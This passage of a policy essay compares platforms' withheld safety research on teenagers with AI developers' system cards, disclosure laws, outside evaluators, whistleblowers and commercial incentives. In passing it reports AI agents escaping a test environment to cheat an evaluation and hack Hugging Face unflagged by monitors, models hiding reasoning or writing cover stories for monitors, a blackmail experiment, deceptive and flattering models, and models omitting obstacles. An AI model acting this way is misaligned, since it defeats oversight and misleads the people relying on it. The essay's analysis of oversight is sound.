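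By contrast, 77% to 91% of TikTok users had daily screen-time reminders, which TikTok switched on by default. Low use of the other tools was therefore partly the company's choice. Plaintiffs also cite a message from a TikTok executive who was willing to accept a 5% drop in the time that minors and excessive users spent on the app, which is 12 minutes a day for a teenager who uses it for four hours.

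Before launching a safety tool, Meta could predict how few people would use it. It forecast that 99% of teenagers would not use its optional reminder to take a break from Instagram, and after launch, 0.4% turned it on. Meta's EU reports don't mention break reminders, so these figures don't contradict them. But the forecast shows that Meta could estimate how much good a safeguard would do, and could have published such estimates for the tools it described to the EU.

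A tool that few people use can't do much about a problem that affects a large share of teenagers, though it may help the few who use it. A report that describes the tool but omits how few people use it will make readers too optimistic.

Plaintiffs cite Instagram data from 2023 suggesting that the app recommended "groomers", adults suspected of inappropriate contact with children, to nearly 2 million minors in three months. They add that 22% of the recommendations led to a follow request. These figures are already shocking, but Knight-Georgetown Institute's *What US Lawsuits Reveal About Platform Design That DSA Reports Don’t* wrongly converts them into nearly half a million minors asking to follow such adults. The 22% is a share of recommendations, not of minors. If each minor saw several recommendations, there could have been far more than half a million requests, from an unknown number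 of minors.

The comparison has other limits. Lawyers suing the companies chose most of the documents, and the companies say they haven't yet had a full chance to respond. Much of the data is American, while the reports are European, and some of the data predates the safeguards it is used to assess. Chapman and Steinberg acknowledge all this. Their case for better reports doesn't depend on every number being right, because the documents clearly show that the companies measure how people use their safety tools.

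### Snap and YouTube

The sequel, *Measuring Risk II* (Chapman and Steinberg, July 2026), applies the same method to YouTube and Snap, the maker of Snapchat. It complicates the answer because it includes safety questions that the companies hadn't studied.

Snap's EU report mentions its Family Center more than 40 times. Plaintiffs say 0.33% of teenage users enrolled in it, though their filing gives no date for the figure and the exhibit behind it is sealed. In an internal message, someone at Snap described the original goal as a feature "we can point regulators, interested parents, and press to".

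Snap's head of user research testified that her team had never studied users' mental health, and that the company had never done research on addiction or anxiety. YouTube's EU report lists break and bedtime reminders, which are on by default for users under 18. In an internal discussion of goals for 2025, YouTube staff wrote that they didn't know whether the reminders worked and "haven't looked too deeply".

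| Company | Safeguard in its 2025 EU report | What US court documents add |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | Screen-time tools | About 1.5% of users had turned on breaks |
| Meta | Parental supervision | 0.38% of young US Instagram users were under supervision |
| Snap | Parental supervision | 0.33% of teenage users were enrolled, at an unknown date |
| YouTube | Break and bedtime reminders | Staff didn't know whether they worked |

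In the first three cases, a useful number existed but the public report left it out. YouTube doesn't seem to have had such a number. Readers of the EU reports couldn't tell these situations apart, because the same description can fit a safeguard that fails, one that nobody uses and one that nobody has tested.

Snap's EU report was better than its rivals' in one respect, because it refers to the company's own measurements of how common self-harm content was on the app. The public version blacks out the figures, but readers at least know the figures exist and can ask for them.

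### From parental controls to AI safeguards

System cards already contain more of the numbers that Chapman and Steinberg found missing. When OpenAI claimed that GPT-6 Astra was better than an older model at staying within its permissions, it published a failure rate for both models. The platforms' EU reports contain few such figures.

But those results came from a test, and the platform documents suggest that readers should also ask how a safeguard performs after release. If a developer writes that a classifier blocks dangerous questions about biology, it should estimate how often the classifier misses one in real use and how often it blocks a student's harmless question. If the developer offers parental controls, it should report how many families use them. In 2025, OpenAI published real-use results for conversations about suicide and psychosis, so such reporting is possible.

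The platforms also show that a legal duty to publish isn't enough if the law lets companies choose which numbers to report. Critics noticed that the first round of EU reports lacked figures on effectiveness. The second round added a few statistics, but most were too general to interpret.

The comparison can't show that AI developers leave out as much as the platforms did, because no court has made public a comparable set of documents from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. The New Mexico case against Meta exposed one chatbot test and some related records, but that is a small sample from a company with a particularly bad history. System cards could be far more complete than the platforms' reports, or they could have similar gaps. For now, outsiders can see which topics the cards neglect, but they can't compare the cards with the developers' internal files.

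### Reasons to keep results back

Some AI safety results would be dangerous to publish in full. If testers find a prompt that gets a model to help with a biological weapon, publishing it would help anyone who wants to build one. Publishing the details of unfixed software flaws, such as the two that GPT-6 Astra found in V8, would likewise help attackers.

Charnock and colleagues distinguish between training a model to behave well and monitoring it for misuse. A developer can usually explain its training methods without making the model easier to abuse. Describing its monitoring system precisely is riskier, because an attacker could use the details to avoid detection. A misaligned model might also learn from them.

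Developers also have a good reason to keep test questions secret, since published questions and answers may end up in a later model's training data and inflate its score. Publishing test scenarios creates a similar problem, because a model that has read about a fictional company with an executive who can be blackmailed may recognise a similar scenario in a later test.

These reasons justify withholding details, but rarely the conclusion. A developer can disclose that its model gave dangerous help in 30% of attempts without publishing the responses. It can publish a score and keep the questions private. If even the score would be useful to an attacker, the developer can give it to a regulator instead.

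Facebook's reasons for secrecy were mostly weaker than AI developers' reasons. A survey showing that girls feel worse about their bodies doesn't help anyone attack Instagram. Publishing its questions also wouldn't make later answers unreliable, as can happen when AI models are trained on published test questions. Facebook did need to protect the people who took part, but publishing percentages wouldn't identify them. It had a better reason to keep secret how it detects predators, because disclosure could help them evade detection, as it could with AI developers' monitoring systems.

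Meta also argued that outsiders would misread its research, and they did misread some of it, including the "one in three" figure. But this argument would justify hiding almost any uncomfortable finding, and AI developers could use it just as easily. Anthropic published its blackmail experiment even though headlines about an evil AI were predictable. Publishing the method and the denominator along with a number is usually the best way to keep it from misleading readers.

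A harder case is a result that the company itself doesn't trust. Meta said it stopped Project Mercury for this reason, and Anthropic gave the same reason for withholding the full results of some tests of Claude Haiku 4.5. Both companies' doubts were reasonable, but Anthropic disclosed the tests and its doubts in the model's system card, while the public learned about Mercury's results from a court filing five years after the study. Disclosing that results are being withheld lets others ask for them or run a better test.

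### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework that also covers the internal use of their models. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk. They may redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe the kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can. As Stelling and colleagues note, a developer that breaks its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, though it isn't clear what counts as a violation.

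New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has similar requirements for frameworks. Both states also require developers to give officials regular, confidential summaries of the risks from internal use. The EU's code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, requires reports to the EU's AI Office on how a company has used a model, including to build other models. Charnock and colleagues point out that neither SB 53 nor the code specifies which facts about internal use a developer must disclose.

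The two state laws mainly address catastrophes. A survey finding that a chatbot makes teenagers feel worse about themselves would not count as one, however many teenagers it covered. A developer could therefore comply with SB 53 without publishing such a survey, the closest equivalent of Facebook's research.

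## How would the public learn of a finding that a company held back?

The public learned of Facebook's research because an employee copied it, and of Project Mercury because school districts sued. AI developers also face two kinds of scrutiny that Facebook largely escaped. Anyone can test a model that is on the market, and some developers let outside evaluators read their internal files. Outsiders have already used both to correct developers' public claims, but they have learned little this way of what developers know about their users.

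### Studying Facebook from outside

Outsiders could repeat some of Facebook's research without its help. Anyone can survey teenagers, and in 2018 a team of economists that included Allcott and Gentzkow paid people to leave Facebook for four weeks and found that their well-being improved slightly. But outsiders couldn't match survey answers to records of what each person had seen, or hide like counts from a random group of users.

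Researchers at New York University gathered some evidence about political advertising without relying on Facebook to release it. Their project, the Ad Observatory, asked volunteers to install a browser extension that copied the ads Facebook showed them. Facebook told the researchers to stop in October 2020. It disabled their accounts on 3 August 2021, the day before two senators asked Zuckerberg for the company's research on young users. One of the researchers, Damon McCoy, later testified in New Mexico about Meta's chatbots.

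Facebook said the extension collected data about people who hadn't agreed to it, and cited a privacy order from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. The researchers replied that these people were advertisers, whose ads were already public. The FTC wrote to Facebook that the order didn't rule out exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest. Facebook had reason to be careful about privacy, because an outside researcher had misused its data and caused a scandal. But it was also deciding whether to allow research that might embarrass it.

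In 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that let journalists and researchers see which posts were spreading on Facebook and Instagram. The closure was a serious loss for people tracking election rumours, but it made little difference to the kind of research Haugen leaked, because CrowdTangle measured how much attention a post got and had no data on how girls felt after seeing it.

Meta's closure of CrowdTangle became part of a European case. In October 2025 the European Commission, which enforces the Digital Services Act, issued preliminary findings against Meta and TikTok. Courthouse News' *EU threatens Meta, TikTok with billions in fines over research 'black box'* (2025) reports that the Commission thinks the companies may have made requesting public data so burdensome that researchers ended up with incomplete or unreliable information, making it nearly impossible to study whether children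 were seeing harmful content. The Commission also objected that Meta had not adequately replaced CrowdTangle. A fine could reach 6% of global revenue, or about $9.9 billion for Meta.

Meta denied breaking the law and said its changes to researcher access met the EU's requirements. TikTok said nearly 1,000 research teams had used its tools and the Commission's demands conflicted with European privacy law. TikTok's complaint deserves an answer, because if a regulator punishes companies both for sharing data and for withholding it, they will become cautious and little research will be done.

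Days after the findings, a stricter rule took effect that requires platforms to give researchers some non-public data. If academics had had a similar right in 2020, they might have repeated Facebook's matched surveys themselves, though they would still have needed to know what to ask for.

### Testing a model that is on sale

Haugen complained that nobody could test Facebook the way independent scientists had tested filtered cigarettes. A released AI model is easier for outsiders to test. Anyone with an account can question it, and a programmer can send it thousands of prompts in an afternoon. If a developer finds that its model gives dangerous advice but doesn't disclose it, someone else can discover the same thing without a leak.

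Outsiders quickly corrected a claim Meta made when it released Llama 4 in April 2025. Meta advertised that Maverick, one of the Llama 4 models, ranked second on LMArena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The ranked version was an experimental one tuned for conversation, not the one Meta let people download. Meta had labelled it as experimental, but many readers thought the ranking applied to the public model. LMArena then tested the public model, which ranked about thirty places lower. Meta said it tries out many custom variants. AIWI, a group that helps AI whistleblowers find legal support, includes the episode in its survey of cases where companies' public claims didn't match what was happening internally.

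This popularity contest had nothing to do with safety, but the same method would work for checking a developer's claim that its chatbot never encouraged self-harm. The correction took days, while Facebook's critics waited years for comparable evidence.

The method works less well for the most dangerous abilities. Most outsiders can use Claude Fable 5.2 but not Mythos 5.2, so they can test how well the safeguards work but not what the model could do without them. Testers who keep asking for help with a pathogen may also lose their accounts. Companies can use their terms of service against testers, as Character.AI suggested when it learned that Meta's contractors had posed as children on its site.

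Developers also tend to show customers a summary of a model's reasoning and keep the full record private. Without that record, a tester can see that a model gave a false answer but often can't tell whether it had worked out the correct one first. The full record isn't always reliable, either. Some of Mills's sources said the most advanced internal models had hidden their reasoning or written a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them.

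Outsiders have even less access to the logs of customers' conversations. A researcher can pretend to be a suicidal teenager and record what ChatGPT replies, but only OpenAI can count how many suicidal teenagers are talking to it. Outsiders are about as badly placed to get this kind of evidence as they were with Facebook. Without the logs, it is also hard for them to judge the safety tests that developers publish. Alan Chan, one of the outside researchers who criticised safeguards on internal models, told reporters that recent incidents suggested the published tests "maybe have not been representative" of where the models had been used, according to Gioino.

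### An attack on another company

Outsiders can't buy access to a model that its developer hasn't released. In July 2026, the public learned about one such model's behaviour because it had attacked another company. Hugging Face, the website for sharing AI models, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had hacked it. Gioino recounts that the attackers were OpenAI models that had escaped from a test environment to cheat on an internal evaluation. OpenAI had deliberately left its usual safeguards off for the test, and its monitoring failed to flag what the agents were doing.

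OpenAI later published a technical report on the incident, and Anthropic disclosed that its own models had hacked three companies during testing. Both companies deserve some credit, but Hugging Face had its own reasons to speak, so OpenAI could hardly have kept the attack secret. If a model had done something equally alarming without leaving OpenAI's computers, there would have been no victim to report it, and the public would have depended on OpenAI, an employee or an evaluator with access to the records to disclose it.

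### What METR can see and publish

METR, the organisation that estimated how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, has had increasing access to the company. For a pilot review in 2025, METR received internal documents and written answers to its questions, and interviewed key employees. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* covers a risk report from February 2026. For that review, METR staff could read five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of the report, saw a draft of an internal review, and got answers to more than two dozen questions.

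In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. It is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish all its safety evidence, because some would help malicious users and some is commercially sensitive. Evaluators are supposed to read the evidence and publish their conclusions. Anthropic says they should not hold shares in the company.

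Facebook had no evaluator with an employee's access to its research on teenagers. Such an evaluator working at Instagram in 2020 would very likely have seen the surveys. Whether the public heard about them would have depended on what the evaluator was allowed to publish.

METR has worked under at least two sets of terms. Its review of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), discloses that Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part. Anthropic did neither, and METR didn't change any of its conclusions during Anthropic's review. Meta had less control over the academics who studied the 2020 election, because it had agreed in advance that it couldn't block any of their results.

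The terms were different for METR's larger study of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Anthropic could remove information that wasn't public, but METR could tell readers about the removals and whether its findings depended on the missing material. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says at the start that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said this information was confidential and could speed up other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table describing the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

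Anthropic's redactions prevent readers from checking METR's reasoning, but readers know roughly where the gaps are. By contrast, parents reading Facebook's transparency reports in 2020 did not know that a large body of research on teenagers was missing from them. Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible, since a description of how to speed up AI research would be valuable to a competitor. But a company could give the same kind of reason for removing something embarrassing, and only METR is in a position to tell the difference.

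### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

METR's work with Anthropic has already exposed a small gap between the company's public and private statements. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its work considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, which METR read, Anthropic was less certain. Its central estimate was just below two, and it thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but it said a speed-up of more than two was plausible.

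Using figures in the private report, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The public sentence matched Anthropic's best guess, so it wasn't false, but it left out the company's doubts about the number. The number mattered because Anthropic later cited the lack of a sustained twofold speed-up as a reason for not raising its risk assessment. Facebook's reply to the senators about screen time was also defensible but incomplete, though Anthropic's omission was milder. The discrepancy in Anthropic's account came out about three months later, through an evaluator the company had invited in.

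METR also disagreed with Anthropic about what the evidence meant. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. METR showed some independence by publishing this about a company whose cooperation it needs. It is harder to know what METR would do if it found something much worse and Anthropic objected to publication.

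### Apollo Research and the UK's institute

Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests whether models scheme against their users or developers, often does so before the models are released. In 2025 it tested an early version of Claude Opus 4 and advised Anthropic against releasing that version because it deceived people so readily. Anthropic released a later version and included Apollo's advice in the system card. However, when a developer publishes an evaluator's findings in its own document, readers have to trust the developer's choice of what to include.

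Developers voluntarily give the UK AI Security Institute, which is part of the British government, early access to models. The institute publishes some of its results itself, such as reports with its American counterpart on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in late 2024. Others appear in developers' system cards. Because its staff can work with secret information about weapons, it can judge some dangers better than a private organisation could, but it can't publish everything it finds. It has no legal power to demand a model, so a developer with something to hide could choose not to send one.

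Outside evaluators can also investigate after something has gone wrong. Two METR staff members and a contractor for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examined the records of the Hugging Face attack for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

All this work focuses on what models might do, especially the catastrophes they might cause. METR's reviews of Anthropic have covered misalignment and the automation of research. None of these evaluators is responsible for searching a developer's files for a survey on teenage loneliness, and even an evaluator with an employee's access might never open those files.

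### Audits without agreed standards

A law that Illinois passed in July 2026 will require large developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028, so they will no longer be able to avoid outside scrutiny by declining to invite anyone. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), it is the first state law to require such audits.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing for herself, doubts that the field is ready for audits. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), she argues that AI companies don't make structured, standardised claims about safety that someone else could verify or disprove. Researchers also have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model would try to escape human control. If a company reports a good score on an alignment test, it is hard to tell whether training made the model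 safer or just taught it to pass.

Her objection is strong. An accountant can check a company's revenue because rules define what counts as revenue, but AI developers have no such rules for "low risk". An auditor could check whether a developer ran the tests it promised, but a developer that promised very little would pass easily. Most safety frameworks are still vague enough that this is a real possibility.

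But even a basic audit could make concealment harder. An auditor doesn't need a theory of alignment to ask for a list of every safety test a developer ran last year and compare it with the system cards. A similar comparison at Facebook would have revealed the research on teenagers. Cotra's point is a stronger objection to the idea that an auditor could certify a model as safe than to this kind of audit.

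### Warnings without documents

Because Haugen released documents, even people who didn't trust her could argue about the evidence. Readers could see, for example, that the "one in three" figure was calculated from a small group of people. AI insiders have mostly offered warnings that outsiders can't check this way.

| Source | Documents made public | Main complaint | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
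| Frances Haugen, 2021 | Thousands of pages | Facebook hid evidence of harm | Facebook said the coverage was misleading |
| "Right to Warn" letter, 2024 | None reported | Contracts kept staff from discussing risks | OpenAI said it was removing some terms |
| Jacob Coxon, September 2026 | None reported | Developers are racing towards superintelligence | A senior Anthropic researcher agreed about the danger |
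| David Robinson, October 2026 | None reported | OpenAI's culture isn't careful enough | OpenAI said it keeps strengthening its practices |
| Axios's sources, November 2026 | None reported | Unreleased models are too hard to control | Both companies said they might slow down |

The "Right to Warn" letter prompted Casey Newton's comparison with Haugen. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its organisers, had worked on governance at OpenAI. Platformer noted that his only specific complaint in the New York Times was that "some employees believed" Microsoft had put a new version of GPT-4 into its Bing search engine without proper testing. Microsoft denied this at the time. OpenAI said it was proud of its safety record and pointed to an anonymous hotline for staff. It was already removing some of the harsher language from its agreements.

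The letter's lack of detail is what one would expect if the agreements were stopping people from speaking, but also if the signatories had no hidden finding to reveal. Readers couldn't tell which was true, and this is a good argument against such agreements even for people who think the risks are exaggerated.

### Coxon and Robinson

Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026 after three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He worked on pretraining, the stage when a model learns from huge amounts of text. According to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), he wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly". He thought their safety work was inadequate under the pressure of competition, though he didn't say it was fake. He also thought private companies shouldn't be making such decisions alone.

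Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, replied the next day that Coxon was right about the danger. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and said Anthropic didn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. He was giving a personal view, but Facebook's head of research would probably not have responded to Haugen this way.

Coxon's resignation is a poor parallel for the Facebook Papers because Facebook was denying that it had a serious problem, while Hubinger, a senior person at Anthropic, agreed in public that the problem could be fatal. However, a company might say for years that AI could be catastrophic and still not disclose the result of a particular test.

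David Robinson's departure from OpenAI is more relevant to system cards because he was responsible for many of them. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) credits him with the safety reports for 12 launches during three and a half years at the company. He announced that he had quit in an essay in The Atlantic in October 2026. According to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026), the essay said that OpenAI had "thrived by trial and error" and that the failures that come with this approach were becoming more dangerous as the technology improved. His example, OpenAI's failure to stop its AI from going rogue during testing, was already public.

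Robinson described his former colleagues as smart people who work hard and try to make good choices. He said the problem was that the "culture is broken", in an interview for *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (Simon, 2026). OpenAI replied that it continues to strengthen its safety and security practices.

Few people would know better than Robinson if OpenAI's system cards had left out something terrible, and news reports of his essay describe a complaint about haste and carelessness. This is some evidence against a large deception in those 12 system cards, but it isn't very strong. He may still have had a duty of confidentiality, and a company that works too fast can miss a danger without hiding anything.

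### Two dozen anonymous sources

The Axios report of 24 November 2026 comes closest to alleging that developers know something the public doesn't. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They said many employees no longer believed the companies' most powerful internal models could be released safely, and that the models had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

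It is hard to dismiss that many sources as a few disgruntled employees. But the article doesn't cite the tests, so readers don't know what the models did, how often they did it or how contrived the situations were. Without those details, Anthropic's blackmail experiment would have sounded much more frightening as an anonymous tip than it did in a paper that described the scenario.

OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and that it had delayed the pretraining of a recent model to improve security. In the replies Mills reports, neither company denied that its internal models are hard to control. A summary of the tests would better address the employees' fears, and the companies could provide one without releasing the models.

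### The risk of sharing information

An AI company employee who wanted to disclose internal research, as Haugen did at Facebook, would have reason to hesitate. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers who had allegedly given information to an outside AI safety group (Washenko, 2026, *OpenAI fires three employees who allegedly shared info*). OpenAI told CBS News that an investigation had confirmed they "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (*OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*).

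Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026) points out that OpenAI hadn't said what the information was. That makes the case impossible to judge. Any company might dismiss someone for sharing an ordinary trade secret, such as details of a new training method, but an unpublished finding that a model was dangerous would be much closer to the Facebook Papers. Either way, other employees will have noticed what happened.

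AIWI has also summarised 16 anonymous disclosures about frontier AI companies between March 2025 and February 2026. According to one entry, OpenAI built a tool that uses internal messages and email to work out which employees had seen leaked information. According to another, it suppressed internal research on AI's negative effects on the economy while publishing more flattering work. If true, this second allegation would be the closest parallel to Facebook's concealment at a company that mainly makes AI, because it involves research on what a product does to people and a choice to publish only the good news. But AIWI relied on public reports and didn't ask the companies for their side, and nobody has published the research in question. The allegation is a reason to look for that research, but it doesn't yet show that the findings are damning.

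### Whom whistleblower laws protect

Haugen took her complaints to the SEC, and American law protects employees from retaliation when they report suspected securities violations to that agency. This helps only if the problem can be described as deceiving investors. Facebook's case fit because it was a listed company that had repeatedly made reassuring statements. Anthropic has now gone public too, so its employees could also go to the SEC if the company made a false statement to shareholders about safety.

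California's SB 53 added protection specifically for whistleblowers at frontier AI developers, covering employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. They need reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk. The act defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to report concerns internally.

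AIWI credits the "Right to Warn" campaign with influencing SB 53, and the law suits the kind of warning the campaign's signatories wanted to give. A safety researcher who believes, based on a test result, that an unreleased model could help someone start an epidemic can tell the attorney general. An engineer in another department who comes across the same result may not count as a covered employee. A researcher whose survey shows a chatbot makes teenagers feel worse about their bodies probably has no protection under the law, because the finding doesn't concern a catastrophe.

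Other laws fill part of this gap. California has long protected employees who report to a government agency what they reasonably believe is a violation of the law. But keeping a survey private may not break any law. The European Union's rules cover more people, including contractors and former employees, and apply to reports of breaches of the AI Act. They protect disclosures to the press only in limited circumstances, such as when the authorities have failed to act or the danger is imminent.

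None of these laws gives employees a general right to copy a company's research and give it to journalists. An employee of an AI developer who found the equivalent of the Instagram surveys would have less protection than a colleague with a well-founded fear of a future catastrophe, even though the public could check the surveys more easily.

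## Do AI developers have different commercial reasons to speak or stay silent?

A finding doesn't need to be leaked if the company is willing to publish it, and that willingness depends partly on how much money publication could cost. Facebook's advertising revenue depended on how long people spent on its apps, so a study finding that heavy use made people unhappy threatened its main source of income. Users who read it might spend less time on the apps, parents might take them away, and lawmakers might demand changes that shortened visits. Even if the study stayed inside the company, staff could cite it when arguing for a change that would lose money.

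Project Daisy, a test that hid like counts on Instagram, slightly reduced negative social comparison, but Instagram's revenue also fell by about 1%. One percent of the whole company's projected 2021 revenue would have been about $1.2 billion, but Instagram earned only part of that revenue, so its loss would have been smaller. Facebook eventually released the feature as a setting that people had to turn on. If it was as unpopular as Instagram's break reminder, which almost no teenagers turned on, it had little effect on either revenue or social comparison. Facebook knew about the revenue loss when it made the decision, but its own team thought the decision was close, so money may not have settled it.

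### Customers who pay for reliability

Frontier AI developers mostly charge people to use their products. A subscriber on a fixed fee pays the same for one conversation as for a hundred, but each extra conversation uses computing power that the developer pays for. Businesses often pay by usage, so the developer earns more when they use the product more, but these customers can compare the bill with the work they got for it. According to The State of AI, an industry news site, Anthropic has said that over 1,000 of its business customers each pay it $1 million or more annually.

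If an AI model deletes a company's files or leaks its customers' records, the company will probably notice and can switch to a rival. The developer therefore has a commercial reason to look for such failures and to warn business customers about any it can't fix. Instagram's advertisers had much less reason to care how teenagers felt, as long as teenagers kept seeing their ads.

Business customers care about only some kinds of safety. A bank wants a model that doesn't reveal account balances, but it loses nothing if the same model makes a lonely teenager dependent on it. Bad news can also frighten buyers away. In its prospectus, the document a company publishes before selling shares to the public, Anthropic warned that a safety controversy could seriously damage its business "whether actual or perceived, and regardless of fault or frequency" (quoted in Lansing, 2026, *Anthropic Wants To Set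 The Rules*). A developer that believes this has reason both to prevent incidents and to avoid talking about them.

AI developers that sell subscriptions still have a motive to please users, who renew subscriptions to chatbots they enjoy. OpenAI launched its flattering version of GPT-4o because the people who tried it had liked it.

### Alarming results as advertising

On the night of 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out a "Critical" cybersecurity rating for its unreleased model Astra, and it announced this the next day. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) defines a model as Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such systems when given only a general goal.

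OpenAI's rating of Astra's cyber capabilities is close to a product description for a company that wants to find the holes in its own software before criminals do. OpenAI gave the news first to Axios, which published it in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed the rating in a post that also previewed the model's release, which began two days later.

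Facebook's research had no promotional value, because a finding that Instagram made some girls feel worse about their bodies would not persuade advertisers to pay more. An AI finding can help sell the model, depending on what it shows. The ability to break into computers is a skill someone might want to buy, but a tendency to conceal problems from the user makes the model a worse product.

| Finding | What publishing it could gain | What publishing it could cost |
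|---|---|---|
| Instagram makes some girls feel worse | Almost nothing | Time on the app, and the advertising revenue it brings |
| A model can break into well-defended systems | Customers who want that skill, and lawmakers' attention | Expensive safeguards and stricter rules |
| A model conceals problems from its user | Some trust from careful buyers | Sales to rivals that seem more reliable |
| Users become dependent on a chatbot | Very little | Subscriptions, and pressure for restrictions |

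Publishing a frightening capability result is therefore weak evidence of a company's honesty. OpenAI's admission that its GPT-6.2 models more often failed to mention obstacles is better evidence, as is Anthropic's admission of regressions on suicide and self-harm, because neither admission is likely to have helped sales. A developer's position most resembles Facebook's when the subject is dependence on chatbots.

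### A bid for favourable rules?

Some critics think the warnings are aimed at lawmakers as well as customers. Lansing, who writes for the newsletter Hard Reset, says that warning loudly about the dangers is good public relations for Anthropic because it makes the company look trustworthy to a suspicious public. Lansing also thinks Anthropic wants to keep control of regulation. The company publicly opposed SB 1047, a California safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, and then endorsed SB 53, which Lansing considers far weaker. In October 2026 Politico reported that Anthropic was quietly promoting its own bill in Congress, which would let the government block the release of a model that posed an imminent risk of killing more than 50 people.

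In the passages of the prospectus that Lansing quotes, Anthropic answers that the rules it supports would apply to Anthropic too, and could raise its costs, delay its models and slow its growth relative to competitors. It adds that regulators have already used its disclosures to justify closer scrutiny of it "compared to less transparent competitors". Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, reports that the company also warned that its position on safety could provoke political retaliation. That warning had some basis, because Anthropic was already in court with the Pentagon over Anthropic's limits on military use of its models.

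An expensive rule can still help Anthropic if smaller companies find it harder to afford, and it is reasonable to suspect this motive in a company with more than $100 billion in the bank. But SB 53's heaviest duties fall on large developers, so the law offers Anthropic little protection from start-ups. Lansing's evidence is consistent with Anthropic wanting rules it can accept, as most companies do, but it doesn't show that Anthropic invented the danger. A self-serving warning can also be true, and GPT-6 Astra did find two unknown flaws in Chrome's software.

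If regulators are harder on a company that publishes its problems than on its less transparent competitors, they give every developer a reason to publish less.

### Deadlines, advertisements and expensive fixes

AI developers share some of Facebook's reasons for silence, and the most constant is probably the pressure to release a model before a rival does. If a worrying result arrives a week before a launch, the company must delay, release the model with an embarrassing disclosure, or decide that the result is less worrying than it seemed. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* that Anthropic acknowledged that its success depends largely on having the best models, and that their abilities could "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures.

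Advertising would bring the AI business closest to Facebook's. OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026. That month Zoë Hitzig, who had just quit the company, warned that it was following Facebook's path. Once a chatbot carries ads, an extra hour of conversation can earn money as well as use computing power. A study finding that the heaviest users were becoming isolated would then threaten revenue, as Facebook's studies of Instagram did. The threat is smaller while most revenue still comes from subscriptions and business customers, but it will grow if advertising does.

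Some findings cost a company money because it has promised to act on them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which defines the Critical rating, commits the company to safeguards while it develops a Critical model, whether or not it plans to release the model. An internal group of OpenAI leaders recommends what safeguards a model needs before release. The company's top leadership can approve or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees the decision.

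Facebook made no comparable promise about its research on teenagers, so a bad result did not commit it to any action. OpenAI's promise makes a dangerous result harder to ignore once the company has it. But it also gives the company a reason to avoid getting such a result, or to rate the model just below the threshold. Outsiders would find it hard to detect a rating that was too low, because the ratings involve so much judgement.

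### OpenAI's pause in August 2026

OpenAI chose the commercially costly rating for Astra and stopped any internal work on the model that did not yet meet stricter security rules. On 18 August it announced a wider slowdown, also reported in ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while it tried smaller ones.

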